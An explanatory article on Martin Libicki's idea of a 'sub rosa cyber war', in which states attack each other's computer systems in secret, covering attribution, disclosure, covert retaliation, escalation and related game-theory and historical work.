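# Martin Libicki's "Sub Rosa Cyber War" (2009): cyber conflicts that both sides keep hidden

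## What Libicki meant by a sub rosa cyber war

A sub rosa cyber war is a conflict in which states attack each other's computer systems and neither side acknowledges it in public. *Sub rosa* is Latin for "under the rose" and means in secret. Martin C. Libicki set out the idea in a 2009 book chapter titled "Sub Rosa Cyber War". He was then at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation that does much of its work for the armed forces. In such a war, both governments keep quiet about their victories and losses, and may even hide that an attack took place.

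The chapter appears in a volume from a June 2009 conference on cyber warfare in Tallinn, Estonia, hosted by the Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence, a NATO-accredited research centre. The organisers announced 29 presentations by researchers from 13 countries (*Conference on Cyber Warfare*, 2009). Christian Czosseck and Kenneth Geers edited the book. In the preface to *The Virtual Battlefield*, Geers (2009) recalled that within hours of his call for papers, a security commentator called n3td3v complained, asking how anyone could hold a conference on something that had never taken place. Geers partly agreed. He wrote that no two modern militaries with cyber capabilities had yet gone to war with each other, that case studies were few, and that much of the information was not public. If two states can keep a cyber conflict hidden, as in Libicki's sub rosa war, the small number of public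 cases does not settle how many conflicts there have been.

Two episodes had made the topic current. The first, in Estonia, opens Libicki's RAND monograph *Cyberdeterrence and Cyberwar* (2009), a study for the US Air Force that covers some of the same ground as the chapter at much greater length. In late April 2007 Estonia moved a Russian war memorial out of central Tallinn. Two days of riots followed, and a distributed denial-of-service attack used thousands of hijacked computers to flood government and bank websites with traffic, so that ordinary users could not reach them. Russia denied responsibility and did not welcome investigators. In January 2008 a court convicted one Estonian of Russian descent for at least part of the attack, but when Libicki wrote, no solid evidence tied the attack to the Russian state. Georgia made a similar accusation against Russia in August 2008, while the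 two countries were at war, but Libicki thought a criminal network might have been involved.

Neither episode was sub rosa. Anyone could see the websites go down, and Estonians accused Russia openly. The doubt concerned only the author.

### Attack, disruption and corruption

In the RAND monograph, Libicki uses "cyberattack" only for one state's deliberate disruption or corruption of a computer system that matters to another state. He calls breaking in only to copy information cyberespionage and treats it separately. The victim of espionage loses only secrets and keeps full use of the system. The law of war rarely treats spying as grounds for war, and every state spies. Libicki later told Dave Bittner of The CyberWire, a cybersecurity podcast, that espionage is a legitimate activity for a state, with a few caveats, and that cyberattack is not.

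It can be hard for the victim to tell spying from an attack. Both begin with breaking into a system, and hidden code left behind to steal files may look just like code meant to destroy them, so a nervous government may mistake spying for an attack.

Disruption makes a system shut down, run at a fraction of its capacity or commit obvious errors. Corruption alters its data or algorithms, so it keeps running but produces wrong results. As a rule of thumb, Libicki writes, the effects of disruption are drastic and immediate, while those of corruption are subtle and may linger or come back. He gives the example of a new missile with no track record. If it goes astray and nobody can recover it, its makers may never learn whether the guidance software contained a mistake or someone had tampered with it.

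### Damage that outsiders may not see

Libicki's RAND monograph gives two reasons why a sub rosa cyber war is possible. One is that the wider world may not see the damage. The monograph contrasts bombing an oil refinery, which causes a fire that anyone can photograph, with corrupting the refinery's control system so that the gasoline has a slightly wrong chemical mix. The gasoline then damages vehicles, but nothing about them shows that a computer was involved.

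Disruption is usually noticeable, especially when the public relies on the service, as in a blackout. But Libicki also describes disruption that nobody notices. A sensor may be silent because it has nothing to report or because an attacker has blocked the channel it reports through. If only other machines use a system, its loss may go unnoticed until a process that depends on it malfunctions. Visibility therefore depends on who uses the system as well as on the type of attack. It is also a poor guide to harm. Scrambling currency records or a military logistics database may hurt a country more than a blackout in one city, even if outsiders see nothing, at least at first.

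The combatants also have trouble seeing the damage. Battle damage assessment is the work of finding out what an attack did to its target. In cyberspace, this means determining whether the attack got in, whether the system really malfunctioned or the defenders faked it, and whether any decision-makers noticed. Libicki points out that the attacker knows which systems it aimed at, but only the victim knows what else depended on them, so each side may have information the other lacks.

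Geers, summarising the chapter in *The Virtual Battlefield*, writes that the difficulty of assessing damage makes a sub rosa war possible. Libicki himself emphasises damage that is not globally visible. The war can stay secret even if both combatants know what damage was done, as long as outsiders do not. The combatants' uncertainty still helps, since a government that is unsure what damage it has suffered or inflicted has little to announce.

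### An author whom nobody can name

The other reason is the difficulty of attribution, or establishing who carried out an attack. Computers leave almost no distinctive physical trace. Attackers can work from a cybercafé or public library, pass their traffic through a chain of other people's machines, or take over a computer that replaces their address with its own. Even a trail that leads to a government network does not prove that the government ordered the attack, according to the RAND monograph, because someone else may have hijacked the network or an official may have acted without orders. Asking who benefits can also mislead, because an enemy of the obvious suspect may have staged the attack to get that state into trouble.

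A disruption attack such as the one on Estonia is obvious to the whole country, which then argues about who did it. The search for the attacker starts later after a corruption attack, because someone must first realise that the figures are wrong and rule out a programming error. By then the intruder's traces may be months old. Convincing the public is even harder, since it has seen neither the cause nor the effect. Libicki notes that the effects of corruption will be apparent only to the attacker and the target, and perhaps not even to them.

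Attribution is still possible. State hackers are more likely than amateurs to have a stock of new techniques, work methodically and operate around the clock. They may also know how a target's weapons, such as surface-to-air missiles, can fail, as well as its computers, and that kind of knowledge is usually secret. A state that spies on a large scale tends to repeat its methods, so investigators can look for them in a later attack. Libicki treats all these signs as matters of probability. They may satisfy an intelligence service but be of little use in public, because releasing the evidence could expose the investigators' methods or weak points in the victim's systems.

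A sub rosa war is possible when the victim can identify the attacker well enough to satisfy its own security services, but the evidence is too weak or too sensitive to show everyone else. A victim with no idea who had attacked it would see only unexplained breakdowns, and there would be no two-sided conflict to hide. Silence would also hide very little if anyone could prove who was responsible.

### How likely an attack is to become public

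Libicki offers a simple rule for the odds of exposure. The chance that an attack is visible is the chance that its effects are visible, multiplied by the chance that people publicly ascribe those effects to a cyberattack and do not put them down to error, accident or bad design:

P(attack becomes public) = P(effects are seen) × P(seen effects are publicly ascribed to a cyberattack)

The following figures are invented, purely to show how the rule works. Take an attack whose effects the public has an even chance of noticing. If people do notice, suppose there is one chance in five that they publicly blame a cyberattack. Then:

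0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1

Nine such attacks in ten would stay hidden. A war, however, is likely to involve more than one. If a state carries out ten attacks of this kind, and the exposure of each is independent of the others, the chance that all ten stay hidden is 0.9^10, or about 0.35. The chance that at least one becomes public is therefore:

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65

That is about 65 percent. A secret that is fairly safe in a single operation is more likely than not to come out by the seventh attack.

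The 65 percent figure assumes that each attack's exposure is independent of the others. If all ten attacks use the same well-hidden technique, they will tend to stay hidden together or come to light together, which lowers the chance of at least one exposure. In the extreme case, where either all ten are exposed or none are, the chance falls to 10 percent, the same as for a single attack, but any discovery exposes the whole campaign.

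An attacker can lower the first factor by corrupting systems rather than disrupting them, and the second by causing errors that look like ordinary software failures. The second also depends on the public mood, because a tense public will catch more real attacks but also see attacks that never took place. Libicki observes that people tend to suspect hostile action behind any spectacular failure. When American Airlines Flight 587 crashed in New York in November 2001, two months after the 11 September attacks, the city reacted for several hours as though terrorists had struck again. The 2003 power cut in the north-eastern United States also had an innocent cause, untended trees in Ohio.

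The rule covers whether people learn that an attack happened, but not whether they learn who did it. The attack on Estonia would score close to 1 on both factors, but people still disputed who was responsible two years later.

### Not knowing and not telling

Public silence about an attack can have different causes, and three situations are easy to confuse. Libicki (2012) provides a way to distinguish them in *The Specter of Non-Obvious Warfare*. He uses "non-obvious warfare" for warfare in which the identity of a warring side, or the fact of war itself, is ambiguous. Cyber war is his main example, but he also applies the term to radio jamming, drones, sabotage, proxy forces and attacks on satellites.

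In one situation, the victim does not know it has been attacked. Libicki's example is Iran, whose engineers were unsure why their uranium centrifuges were wearing out so fast until outside experts discovered and analyzed the Stuxnet worm. A government in this position is not hiding the attack, because as far as it can tell, it has a maintenance problem.

A victim may also know that it has been attacked but not by whom, so that the doubt concerns, in Libicki's phrase, "the actor not the act". He adds a variant that matters in diplomacy, in which the victim is certain but the rest of the world is not, and the victim holds back from a response that others would regard as unprovoked. Its problem is a lack of proof, whether or not it speaks publicly.

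In the strict sense, a sub rosa cyber war is one that both governments know about and neither discloses. They may have no doubt about the attack or who carried it out, but the public doesn't know. Most of the warfare Libicki describes in the 2012 article requires only the attacker to conceal it, from the victim as well as others. He discusses the sub rosa case only late in the article, when he considers a victim that retaliates by equally covert means.

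A government can pass from one of these situations to the next. It may first blame a faulty component, then find signs of tampering, then suspect a particular rival, and only then have to decide whether to speak. In an article for the Israeli journal *Military and Strategic Affairs*, Libicki notes that the purpose of a cyberattack can remain obscure even when it is clear that an attack took place and who carried it out. Two governments may therefore know that they are fighting each other but have different ideas of why.

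Libicki argues that both sides may stay silent to keep their freedom of action, believing that publicity would complicate negotiations and could escalate the conflict in severity or scope. He warns that without outside scrutiny, the people who run such operations may do things they could not defend in public. He also warns that both governments may be too confident that no third party knows what their hackers are doing to each other.

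## The case for silence and the case against it

Coercion means using harm, or the threat of more harm, to make a government change its policy. In the RAND monograph, Libicki suggests that a sub rosa cyber war may be a good way to coerce a government, because the less the public knows, the easier the government may find it to give way, especially if the concession is hidden too. But he also writes that coercing a state, especially a democracy, usually takes damage that the public can see and can link to the coercer and its cause, and the public can do neither in a sub rosa cyber war.

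### What the attacker gains

The argument depends on what the target's leaders fear. Suppose hidden attacks are hurting a country's economy. The leaders cannot blame a foreign enemy without disclosing the attacks, so voters blame them. They could change the policy the attacker objects to, give some other reason for the change, and hope the attacks stop. The attacker is betting that they fear this less than being blamed for a slump. Once the attacks are public, the same concession looks like surrender, and public opinion is likely to push the government to stand firm.

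Hidden coercion works only if the target's new policy doesn't look unwise in itself or contradict the old one too sharply. A government could let a trade complaint lapse without much explanation, but it could hardly give up territory that way, so the method suits modest demands.

The attacker must also make itself known to the victim. Libicki suggests a letter posted before the attack that arrives after it, a message left inside the target's system, or a display of knowledge that only an intruder could have. Other countries would not see these signs, but a sub rosa coercer needs to convince only the victim.

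Credibility is a harder problem. Thousands of tanks on a border need no demonstration, but a government that receives a threat against its computers may doubt that the sender knows of any weakness its own staff have missed. The attacker therefore has to strike to be believed, and the strike may show the victim which weakness to fix, leaving the attacker in need of another way in. Public silence doesn't stop the victim's technicians from fixing it, though it may keep technicians elsewhere from learning of the danger. Libicki notes that a technique may work again on another target if the first victim is unlikely to share its experience.

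States may also have motives for silence other than coercion. In his 2011 article *The Strategic Uses of Ambiguity in Cyberspace*, Libicki imagines Israel threatening Iran with cyberattacks if Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group linked to Iran, attacks Israel. Israel would do better to make the threat privately, because if Hezbollah knew of it, the group could extract favours from Iran by threatening to provoke an Israeli attack. Libicki also considers the civil war in Libya, where Western hackers might have disabled government equipment without visibly committing their own states. If the war dragged on, those states could pretend they had never intervened, and would be under no obligation to send more help.

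Silence can also suit states that are not involved. No reputable analyst doubts that Israel has nuclear weapons, but Israel has never confirmed it, which lets other governments resist public pressure to build their own. Libicki calls this official doubt a "fig leaf" that other states can adopt even if it fools nobody. An unacknowledged cyberattack gives other states the same cover.

### What the victim gains

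The victim's simplest motive for silence is embarrassment. A country under physical attack can present itself as David facing Goliath, Libicki writes, but a country whose systems have been hacked mainly looks careless. His example is North Korea, whose forces shelled a South Korean island in late 2010 and killed four people. If South Korea had responded by disrupting a North Korean factory through its computers, North Korea could have objected only by admitting the intrusion and then showing that South Korea was responsible, rather than the United States, Japan or China. Such an attack would have been hard to carry out, since North Korea had almost no networks that an outsider could reach.

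Libicki gives more practical reasons for silence in the RAND monograph. A country that announces an attack shows other hackers that its systems are weak, and may invite more attacks. The original attacker presumably knows which weaknesses it used, so silence hides them mainly from third parties. But a public complaint can also help the attacker assess the damage, because to prove its case, the victim has to show which systems failed and how.

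Libicki also argues for discretion because the public may overreact, citing two data breaches in which few of the stolen records led to fraud. Hackers obtained 163,000 customer records from the data company ChoicePoint in 2005, and about 800 cases of identity theft followed, or 0.5 percent. The 2008 breach at the Hannaford supermarket chain exposed 4.2 million card numbers and led to 1,800 cases of fraud, or about 0.04 percent. Both cases were thefts of information and not cyberattacks in his sense, so they are better evidence of how people react to bad news than of the damage a hostile state could do.

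Disclosing an attack also creates pressure to say and do more. A government that announces an attack but names nobody will have to explain why, and freelance hackers may retaliate against whomever they suspect. If it names a state without strong evidence, that state can accuse it of slander. If the evidence is strong, its own public may demand revenge while foreign governments urge restraint. Israel can promise to respond "at a time and place of our choosing" because it has a long record of responding to physical attacks. No country had such a record in cyberspace when Libicki wrote, so a government that named its attacker would have had to decide quickly how to respond. Silence postpones these decisions and leaves room to negotiate before the public demands revenge.

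Silence can also close off choices. Iran at first denied that the Stuxnet worm had done any harm, and its president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, admitted only in late November 2010 that a worm had caused a great deal of trouble. Libicki observes that calling Stuxnet an act of war by then would have been quite a reversal.

### Hitting back in secret

A victim that says nothing in public can still retaliate sub rosa, hitting back in cyberspace so that only the two governments' security services know of it. In the RAND monograph, Libicki finds that this makes most sense when the original attack is not public, or when the victim cannot openly make its case against the attacker. The retaliator does not have to choose what to reveal, but can still show the other leadership that it is displeased and that further attacks will have consequences. Because the attacker's public has heard nothing, the attacker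 can let the matter drop without facing demands for revenge.

Libicki thinks retaliation may work best in secret when the target is a government that did not order an attack but tolerates the hackers who carried it out. Such retaliation is meant more to make the government police its own territory than to punish a crime, and that is hard to justify to outsiders without proof of something like gross negligence.

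Libicki explains how secret retaliation can backfire when the victim is unsure who attacked it, though he calls the idea seductive. It may seem safe because a wrong guess would apparently do the retaliator almost no harm. The real attacker would know what it had done and probably understand the message, while an innocent state hit by mistake would suffer an unexplained breakdown, not know that anyone was punishing it, and have no particular reason to suspect the retaliator.

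### How secret retaliation goes wrong

Secrecy can lead the victim's government to retaliate on weak evidence. An intelligence or law enforcement agency that never has to defend its findings in public may present a doubtful attribution as certain, and the people who authorise retaliation may not challenge it. A government may also choose to retaliate in secret because its evidence would not persuade outsiders, so some of the cases that most need outside scrutiny don't get it.

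The aftermath may not settle the doubt. If attacks continue after retaliation, Libicki argues, the retaliator should become less sure that it hit the right party, since an innocent state could not have called them off. Some invented figures show how much difference this can make. Suppose that a government is 80 percent sure of its attribution. A guilty state would carry on half the time after retaliation, and the attacks are certain to continue if the retaliation hit the wrong state. If they do continue, the probability that the attribution was right becomes:

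(0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1) ≈ 0.67

A guilty attacker that understands this has a reason to keep attacking and act innocent.

An innocent state harmed by mistaken retaliation may also find out who hit it. If the real attacker learns of the mistake, it can tell the injured state who was responsible, play down its own part, and portray the retaliator as both rash and sneaky. To avoid confessing, it can instead pass on hints that make the injured state's investigation much easier. Or it can blackmail the retaliator by threatening to expose it.

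The injured state may already know more than the retaliator thinks. Libicki points out that countries that share little but a dislike of the United States sometimes exchange intelligence, as Iraq and Serbia did on how to defeat American aircraft. Someone who objects to the retaliation may also leak it. Even without proof, the injured state may have suspicions strong enough to damage relations, and it may be angrier because it doesn't know why anyone would attack it.

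A third party could cause such a mistake. Libicki describes an outside state that secretly introduces faults into the surveillance or command systems of two countries drifting towards war, hoping to make them hesitate. Each country would probably blame the other at first and keep the accusation private out of embarrassment, so nobody else could correct it.

Libicki's RAND monograph describes two problems with secret retaliation that remain even when the victim has correctly identified the attacker. First, to keep the retaliation secret, the victim must avoid power plants and other systems whose failure the public would notice, or make the damage look accidental, in which case the other government may miss the message. The remaining targets may matter to the opponent's intelligence and police services but not directly to its public. Second, the opponent can reveal the retaliation whenever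 publicity suits it. Libicki therefore thinks that a victim planning to retaliate in secret may first need to make the conflict partly public by disclosing the original attack, so that people hear the reason for the retaliation before they hear of the retaliation itself.

### Where Libicki comes down

Libicki starts from the view that "full disclosure is the best policy" in normal circumstances. Governments overrate their ability to control information, and when the truth comes out they lose credibility and may look incompetent. He cites the Soviet cover-up of the Chernobyl accident as an example. A government also has to disclose an attack before it can respond openly, whether it retaliates or uses legal, diplomatic or economic measures. Going public lets it explain what the response is meant to achieve.

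Publicizing an attack also rallies citizens behind the government and makes them pay more attention to information security. It gives the government more freedom to adopt security measures that people would otherwise oppose, though not every citizen will welcome that. If the public can already see that a system has failed, naming an attacker takes some of the blame off the companies that run it.

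Disclosure alone may sometimes stop the attacks. An attacker that believed it was retaliating may learn that the other side had never attacked it, and a government whose hackers acted without orders may tighten its control over them. Libicki expects disclosure to achieve less when the motive is coercion. A determined attacker can deny everything, or demand evidence that the victim cannot release, and may suffer only temporary embarrassment.

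Libicki offers no general rule for choosing between disclosure and silence. A decision chart in the RAND monograph lists sub rosa retaliation three times, each time with the word "maybe", and once gives telling the public as the alternative. His clearest advice concerns attacks that are already private. He thinks a response that conveys displeasure and resolve to the other side's leaders, without making either side lose face, is "probably the least bad way" out of a dangerous situation. He asks whether a sub rosa cyber war would be worthwhile but never says it would, and he says very little in his analysis supports the wisdom of cyber war in general. His 2011 article ends by warning that a lack of accountability is "inherently dangerous" because of the freedom it gives hackers, even when a state is right to think it will escape blame.

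Libicki prefers disclosure but cautiously supports a quiet response. These positions are easier to reconcile if one separates keeping quiet about an attack from retaliating in secret. The case for keeping quiet is much stronger, because it mainly risks the government's own credibility, whereas a government that retaliates in secret on doubtful evidence may injure an innocent country and then depend on its enemy not to mention the retaliation.

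### A model of when to blame

In *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame* (2017), Edwards, Furnas and colleagues modeled the victim's choice as a two-player game. Player A decides whether to attack. If A attacks, A gains G and player B, the victim, loses L. B then decides whether to blame A.

A is either vulnerable to blame or not. It may be vulnerable because B can counterattack, or because exposure would hurt it politically. B is either knowledgeable, which means that it knows whether blame would hurt A, or not. The payoffs are as follows, with every quantity zero or greater:

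| Outcome | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 0 |
| B blames a vulnerable A | G − l | −L + g |
| B blames an A that is not vulnerable | G | −L − c if B is knowledgeable, −L − C if not |
| B does not blame A | G | −L − N if B is knowledgeable, −L − n if not |

Here l is the harm that blame does to a vulnerable attacker, and g is what the victim gains by it. c and C are the accuser's losses from an accusation that does the attacker no harm, including lost reputation and any retaliation by A. C is at least as large as c, because an accusation made on little evidence does more damage to the accuser. N and n are the losses from doing nothing. N is at least as large as n, because people judge inaction more harshly if the government knows enough to act.

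By the time B chooses, it has already lost L, so L does not affect the decision. A knowledgeable B always blames a vulnerable A. It blames an A that is not vulnerable only if N is greater than c. If B is not knowledgeable, it has to rely on its estimate, v, of the probability that A is vulnerable. Its average payoff from blaming, leaving L aside, is v × g − (1 − v) × C, and its payoff from not blaming is −n. Blame therefore pays if:

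v > (C − n) / (g + C)

Edwards and colleagues' main result is that a victim may be rational to tolerate an attack even if it knows exactly who was responsible. This happens when blame would not hurt the attacker and would harm the victim more than inaction would. They use this to explain why Syria did not blame Israel, or immediately acknowledge the attack, after Israel destroyed a nuclear facility that Syria was building. Blaming Israel and then doing nothing would have made Syria look weak. They also find that better attribution rarely helps the victim by itself, because an attacker that has nothing to fear from blame will attack however well the victim can identify it.

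The formula also shows why it matters whether the public knows about an attack. Suppose g is 2 and C is 6. If only the government knows about the attack, inaction may do B no harm, so n is 0 and B should blame A only if v is above 6/8, or 75 percent. If the attack is public and the outcry raises n to 4, the threshold falls to 2/8, or 25 percent. Evidence too weak to justify an accusation over a secret attack could therefore be enough if the attack is public. Edwards and colleagues describe a similar case from 2016, when growing public pressure led the United States to blame Russia for hacking the Democratic National Committee, although President Obama doubted that shaming Russia would work.

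The model covers only part of Libicki's problem. A government can announce an attack without naming a culprit, so declining to blame someone is different from hiding an attack. B also has no separate option to retaliate in secret or make a hidden concession. Exposure and counterattack have the same two payoffs, g and l. The game has only one round, so c and C include any later consequences. The model assigns no payoff to an innocent country hit by misdirected retaliation. Because g cannot be negative, blaming a vulnerable attacker never leaves the victim worse off than silence. This assumption excludes a victim that could hurt its attacker but keeps quiet for fear of what the attacker would do next.

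## How a hidden cyber war escalates or ends

Escalation is a rise in the severity or scope of a conflict, including a move from cyberattack to physical force. Libicki thinks two governments may find it easier to stop a cyber conflict they keep secret than one they fight in public. Researchers disagree about whether secrecy has this effect.

In the RAND monograph, Libicki suggests that when one state secretly attacks another and the victim secretly hits back, the first attacker's leaders may prefer to stop after that one exchange. Their citizens do not know about it, so they are not demanding revenge. The leaders also have less need to show resolve, because allies and rivals are not watching how they respond, and they can judge a further attack by its benefits and drawbacks.

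A government also risks less by doing nothing in cyberspace than on a battlefield. Libicki's workshop paper *Pulling Punches in Cyberspace* (2010) compares a cyberattack to a raid. A country that does not respond to an invasion may cease to exist, but the effects of a raid pass. Retaliation cannot disarm the other side's hackers, so holding back leaves them no more dangerous than before.

Libicki points out in the RAND monograph that a state that attacks in order to coerce, and then doesn't respond to retaliation, reveals its weakness. It may feel a great need to prove that nobody can coerce it. Hiding the exchange from the public doesn't reduce that need, because the government it wants to impress already knows what happened. Secrecy should therefore help most when the first attack was a mistake or served some minor purpose, and least when it was meant to coerce, which is the purpose Libicki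 had in mind when he made his case for a hidden war.

The argument also assumes that the public is more eager to fight than the government. In the 2010 paper, Libicki considers the opposite case, in which both governments are hawkish and fear that their publics are not. Secrecy then lets them keep attacking each other without interference. He thinks this case is less likely, because outside observers usually make it harder for leaders to back down.

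### Why secret attacks are hard to control

Secrecy rules out power plants and other conspicuous targets, unless the damage can pass for an accident. In the 2010 paper, Libicki imagines an attack on a power network whose operators tell the public that the damage was accidental but tell their government that it was deliberate, so that only the leaders get the attacker's message. But so many people would have to keep the secret that he expects someone would leak it. Banks are unsuitable too, unless the bankers agree to keep the attack secret. He thinks the best targets are the intelligence services' systems, especially any that the government would rather not admit having. But those systems are usually cut off from outside networks, so hackers can rarely reach them.

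Libicki adds that closed societies make good targets for hidden attacks, while open societies such as the United States make poor ones because they struggle to keep an attack quiet. In a secret exchange between a democracy and a dictatorship, the news is therefore more likely to break in the democracy.

A state that avoids public targets to prevent an outcry has to work close to systems where a small misjudgment could frighten the other side's leaders. Libicki lists systems that an attacker should leave alone if it wants to avoid escalation, including a government's internal security systems, its strategic warning systems and its military command and control. The government's leaders might take an attack on any of these as preparation for war or as an attempt to overthrow them. Libicki does allow some corruption of intelligence data, enough to force the other side into tedious new checks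 but not enough to make it feel "naked in its ignorance".

An attacker is likely to misjudge the effects of an attack because it seldom knows what else depends on its target. An attack meant to cut electricity for a few days could break equipment and cut power for months. Raising the pressure in small steps may not help. In the RAND monograph, Libicki describes an attacker that tries harder and harder with no result, then causes a slight annoyance, then achieves nothing again, until it suddenly crosses the line into strategic conflict.

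In 2010 Libicki added that nobody had yet seen a tit-for-tat exchange in cyberspace, so governments had no agreed thresholds to respect. He also thought the range between the mildest noticeable attack and the harshest possible one was narrow. Hacking goes on all the time, so retaliation has to be fairly strong to stand out, and he saw little sign that even an all-out cyberattack would do more harm than a good-sized hurricane. He concluded that as long as a conflict stays in cyberspace, the fact of retaliation will matter more to the other side than its size. The range is narrower still in a secret war, because the other government has to notice the retaliation without its public noticing too.

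### One exchange and four choices

In an invented example, two states, Norland and Estria, are quarrelling over fishing rights. Norland secretly corrupts the records that Estria's navy uses to order spare parts, and sends a private message linking the damage to the quarrel. Estria quietly corrupts staff records at Norland's intelligence service. Norland can now stop, repeat its attack, widen its targets or disclose what Estria did.

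If Norland stops, Estria sees nothing new go wrong. But it would see the same thing if Norland's next attack had failed, or had succeeded without anyone noticing. Suppose that Estria gives even odds that Norland has stopped, and that a continuing campaign of corruption would escape its notice for a month 40 percent of the time. After one quiet month, the probability that Norland has stopped is:

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4) ≈ 0.71

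If each month is independent, a second quiet month raises the probability that Norland has stopped to about 0.86. If Norland had been disrupting systems, with only a 5 percent chance of going unnoticed for a month, a single quiet month would have raised that probability to about 0.95. The attacks best suited to a secret war are therefore the ones whose end is hardest to confirm. Norland has the same difficulty confirming that Estria has stopped, and either side may mistake an ordinary software fault for a new attack.

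Norland will probably need another way in to repeat the attack. If the second attack works, Estria learns that Norland had another way in and that its own retaliation did not deter Norland. It may also begin to doubt that it retaliated against the right state. If the attack has no visible effect, Norland can't tell whether it failed or Estria is hiding the damage. Each round uses up weaknesses the attackers can exploit, so a series of similar attacks may get weaker even if neither government has decided to de-escalate.

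An attacker's decision to widen its targets is the hardest for the other side to interpret. Norland may attack Estria's police databases simply because the navy's records are now too well defended, while Estria's leaders wonder whether Norland is helping their opponents to bring them down. If the police share a server with the navy, Norland may not have intended the wider damage. Restraint is no easier to recognise because, as Libicki notes in the RAND monograph, the enemy may have chosen to spare an untouched target or been unable to break into it. If Norland leaves Estria's hospitals alone, Estria can't be sure that this was a choice.

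Norland can also disclose Estria's attack and present itself as the victim. Estria will answer that Norland struck first, but this will sound like an invented excuse because Estria said it only after being caught. Both publics now know about the conflict, so their governments face the pressure for revenge that secrecy had prevented. Estria may reasonably infer that Norland no longer wants a quiet settlement and may be preparing its people for something worse. Norland also finds out how much Estria can prove.

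### How Libicki thought such wars end

Each of these choices is a signal, and Libicki doubts that signals in cyberspace are clear enough to end a conflict. In the "Signaling to a Close" section of the RAND monograph, he draws a comparison with Israel and the Palestinian group Hamas. Israel had a policy of retaliating for terrorism, and both the damage and the attacker were usually clear. But Israel also struck whenever it saw a good opportunity, so Hamas could expect an attack even when it had done nothing recently. Nor did Israel respond to every rocket from Gaza, where militants had fired more than 3,000 by May 2008, killing 15 people. When Israel launched a large operation the following winter, the lack of a clear trigger made observers suspect other motives. Libicki argues that if signals failed there, they will work even less well where both the attacker and the damage are in doubt.

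Libicki's section on "Terminating Cyberwar" concerns cyber war in general. He expects such a war to end in exhaustion or concessions because neither side can disarm the other. He describes three ways this could happen. The two sides could negotiate an end, they could de-escalate tacitly, or the attacks could gradually stop.

Each state would have trouble checking that the other was keeping an agreement. Either could cheat by switching from disrupting systems to corrupting them in subtler ways, and outside hackers could pose as one of the parties. Disarmament would do little to prevent attacks, since cyberattacks depend more on the victim's weaknesses than on a stock of weapons. Opening networks to inspection would show the inspectors how to break in. Libicki does see one unusual bargaining tool, which is that an attacker can offer to repair the damage by revealing the code it planted or handing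 over the key to data it encrypted. He advises against this if fighting is likely to resume soon.

Tacit de-escalation lets the two governments avoid formally settling the original quarrel. But it is even harder to monitor than a formal agreement, because both sides have only a rough idea of what counts as a violation.

The last route requires the least from either side. A government that finds its attacks getting harder and less useful can stop, even if the other side doesn't notice. Since it has promised nothing, nobody can accuse it of cheating if a system later breaks. This seems the natural end for a sub rosa war, because a formal agreement would be another secret that could leak. However, a government that stops usually hopes for something in return, and its opponent won't reward restraint it hasn't noticed.

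In 2010 Libicki put the secret case into a wider scheme. An overt attack is one that the attacker boasts about. An obvious attack is one that the public can see but nobody claims, and a covert attack is one that the attacker tries to hide altogether. The victim can respond in any of the same three ways, with different risks:

| Response | Overt attack | Obvious attack | Covert attack |
|---|---|---|---|
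| **Overt** | Open cyber war | The victim has to argue its case against a denial, and may have the wrong state | The victim has to reveal the attack first, then face a denial |
| **Obvious** | The disguise is pointless, because everyone knows the motive | The disguise fools nobody, but both sides can deny everything and settle | If outsiders trace the response, the victim's excuse looks contrived |
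| **Covert** | The attacker decides whether to tell, and the victim's public asks why it did nothing | The victim shows both displeasure and restraint, but may not deter other states | Sub rosa cyber war |

Under this scheme, two governments can save face and reach an understanding even when everyone suspects what they deny. When both the attack and the response are covert, Libicki expects the exchange to go on until one side concedes, openly or tacitly, or the attacks become public. Otherwise, it may continue until both sides have strengthened their systems so much that attacking is no longer worthwhile.

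Libicki also describes how each government can use the threat of exposure against the other. Each knows that exposure would embarrass it, but hopes that the other side fears it more. He compares this to a game of chicken, in which two drivers head for each other and the first to swerve loses. A government might then make concessions just to keep the exchange hidden. The people involved would mostly belong to intelligence services, which by their nature distrust each other and seldom negotiate settlements.

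*Crisis and Escalation in Cyberspace* (Libicki, 2012) keeps the division of attacks and responses into overt, obvious and covert, and gives "sub rosa escalation" its own heading alongside escalation into physical and economic warfare. It recommends managing a crisis by reducing other states' incentives to step in and by controlling the narrative. Secrecy helps keep other states out, since they are unlikely to join a fight they don't know about. But it is a poor way to control the narrative once the fight comes to light, because the government then has to explain both the attacks and its silence.

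### Rivals that kept each other's secrets

The best historical evidence for Libicki's mechanism comes from physical warfare. In *Secret Wars* (2018), Carson studied covert intervention in foreign wars from the First World War to the American occupation of Iraq. He found that other major powers almost always detected these interventions but often helped to hide them. Carson calls this "collusion", which, according to Lawfare's review of the book, mostly means tacit cooperation rather than an explicit deal.

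Libicki's most striking case is the Korean War, in which Soviet pilots secretly fought American pilots for two years, as Arbitter (2020) recounts in a review for *Small Wars Journal*. This became public in the early 1990s through interviews with the pilots and access to Soviet archives. Declassified American intelligence documents then showed that US officials had known at the time and had worked to keep it secret.

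Carson's explanation resembles Libicki's. As H-Diplo's *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars* summarises it, secrecy hides an intervention from hawkish publics that might push for a wider war, and it also signals to the rival government that the intervention will stay limited. The Korean War supports both ideas, because two nuclear-armed states killed each other's airmen and the fighting between them did not spread.

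Korea is weaker evidence that secrecy helps end a conflict. The air battles went on for two years, so the silence limited the fighting without ending it. The two powers were also fighting over a third country, whereas in a sub rosa cyber war each side attacks the other's systems. American officials knew who their opponents were and could count the aircraft they lost. Governments in a cyber conflict may not know who attacked them or how much damage was done, which makes a rival's restraint harder to see.

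### When cyber operations calm a crisis

Healey and Jervis (2020), in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability*, argue that the effect of cyber operations depends on the political situation. In relative peace, or when both sides strongly want to limit a conflict, cyber operations can act as a "pressure release". States find them less threatening than armed force because they are covert and temporary and cause no casualties. This is close to Libicki's argument, though Healey and Jervis treat secrecy as one of several calming features.

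Healey and Jervis's other three mechanisms are destabilising. Cyber conflict can spark a crisis if states fight in cyberspace over increasingly vital interests. When geopolitical crises are frequent, governments are tempted to make more aggressive cyber moves and are less willing to accept the other side's attacks as mere pressure release. In the third mechanism, escalation inversion, cyber conflict comes before armed conflict. Libicki's RAND monograph suggests one way this could happen. Victims repair their systems quickly, so a state that has disabled an enemy's military networks has to send in its forces within hours, or at most days, to benefit.

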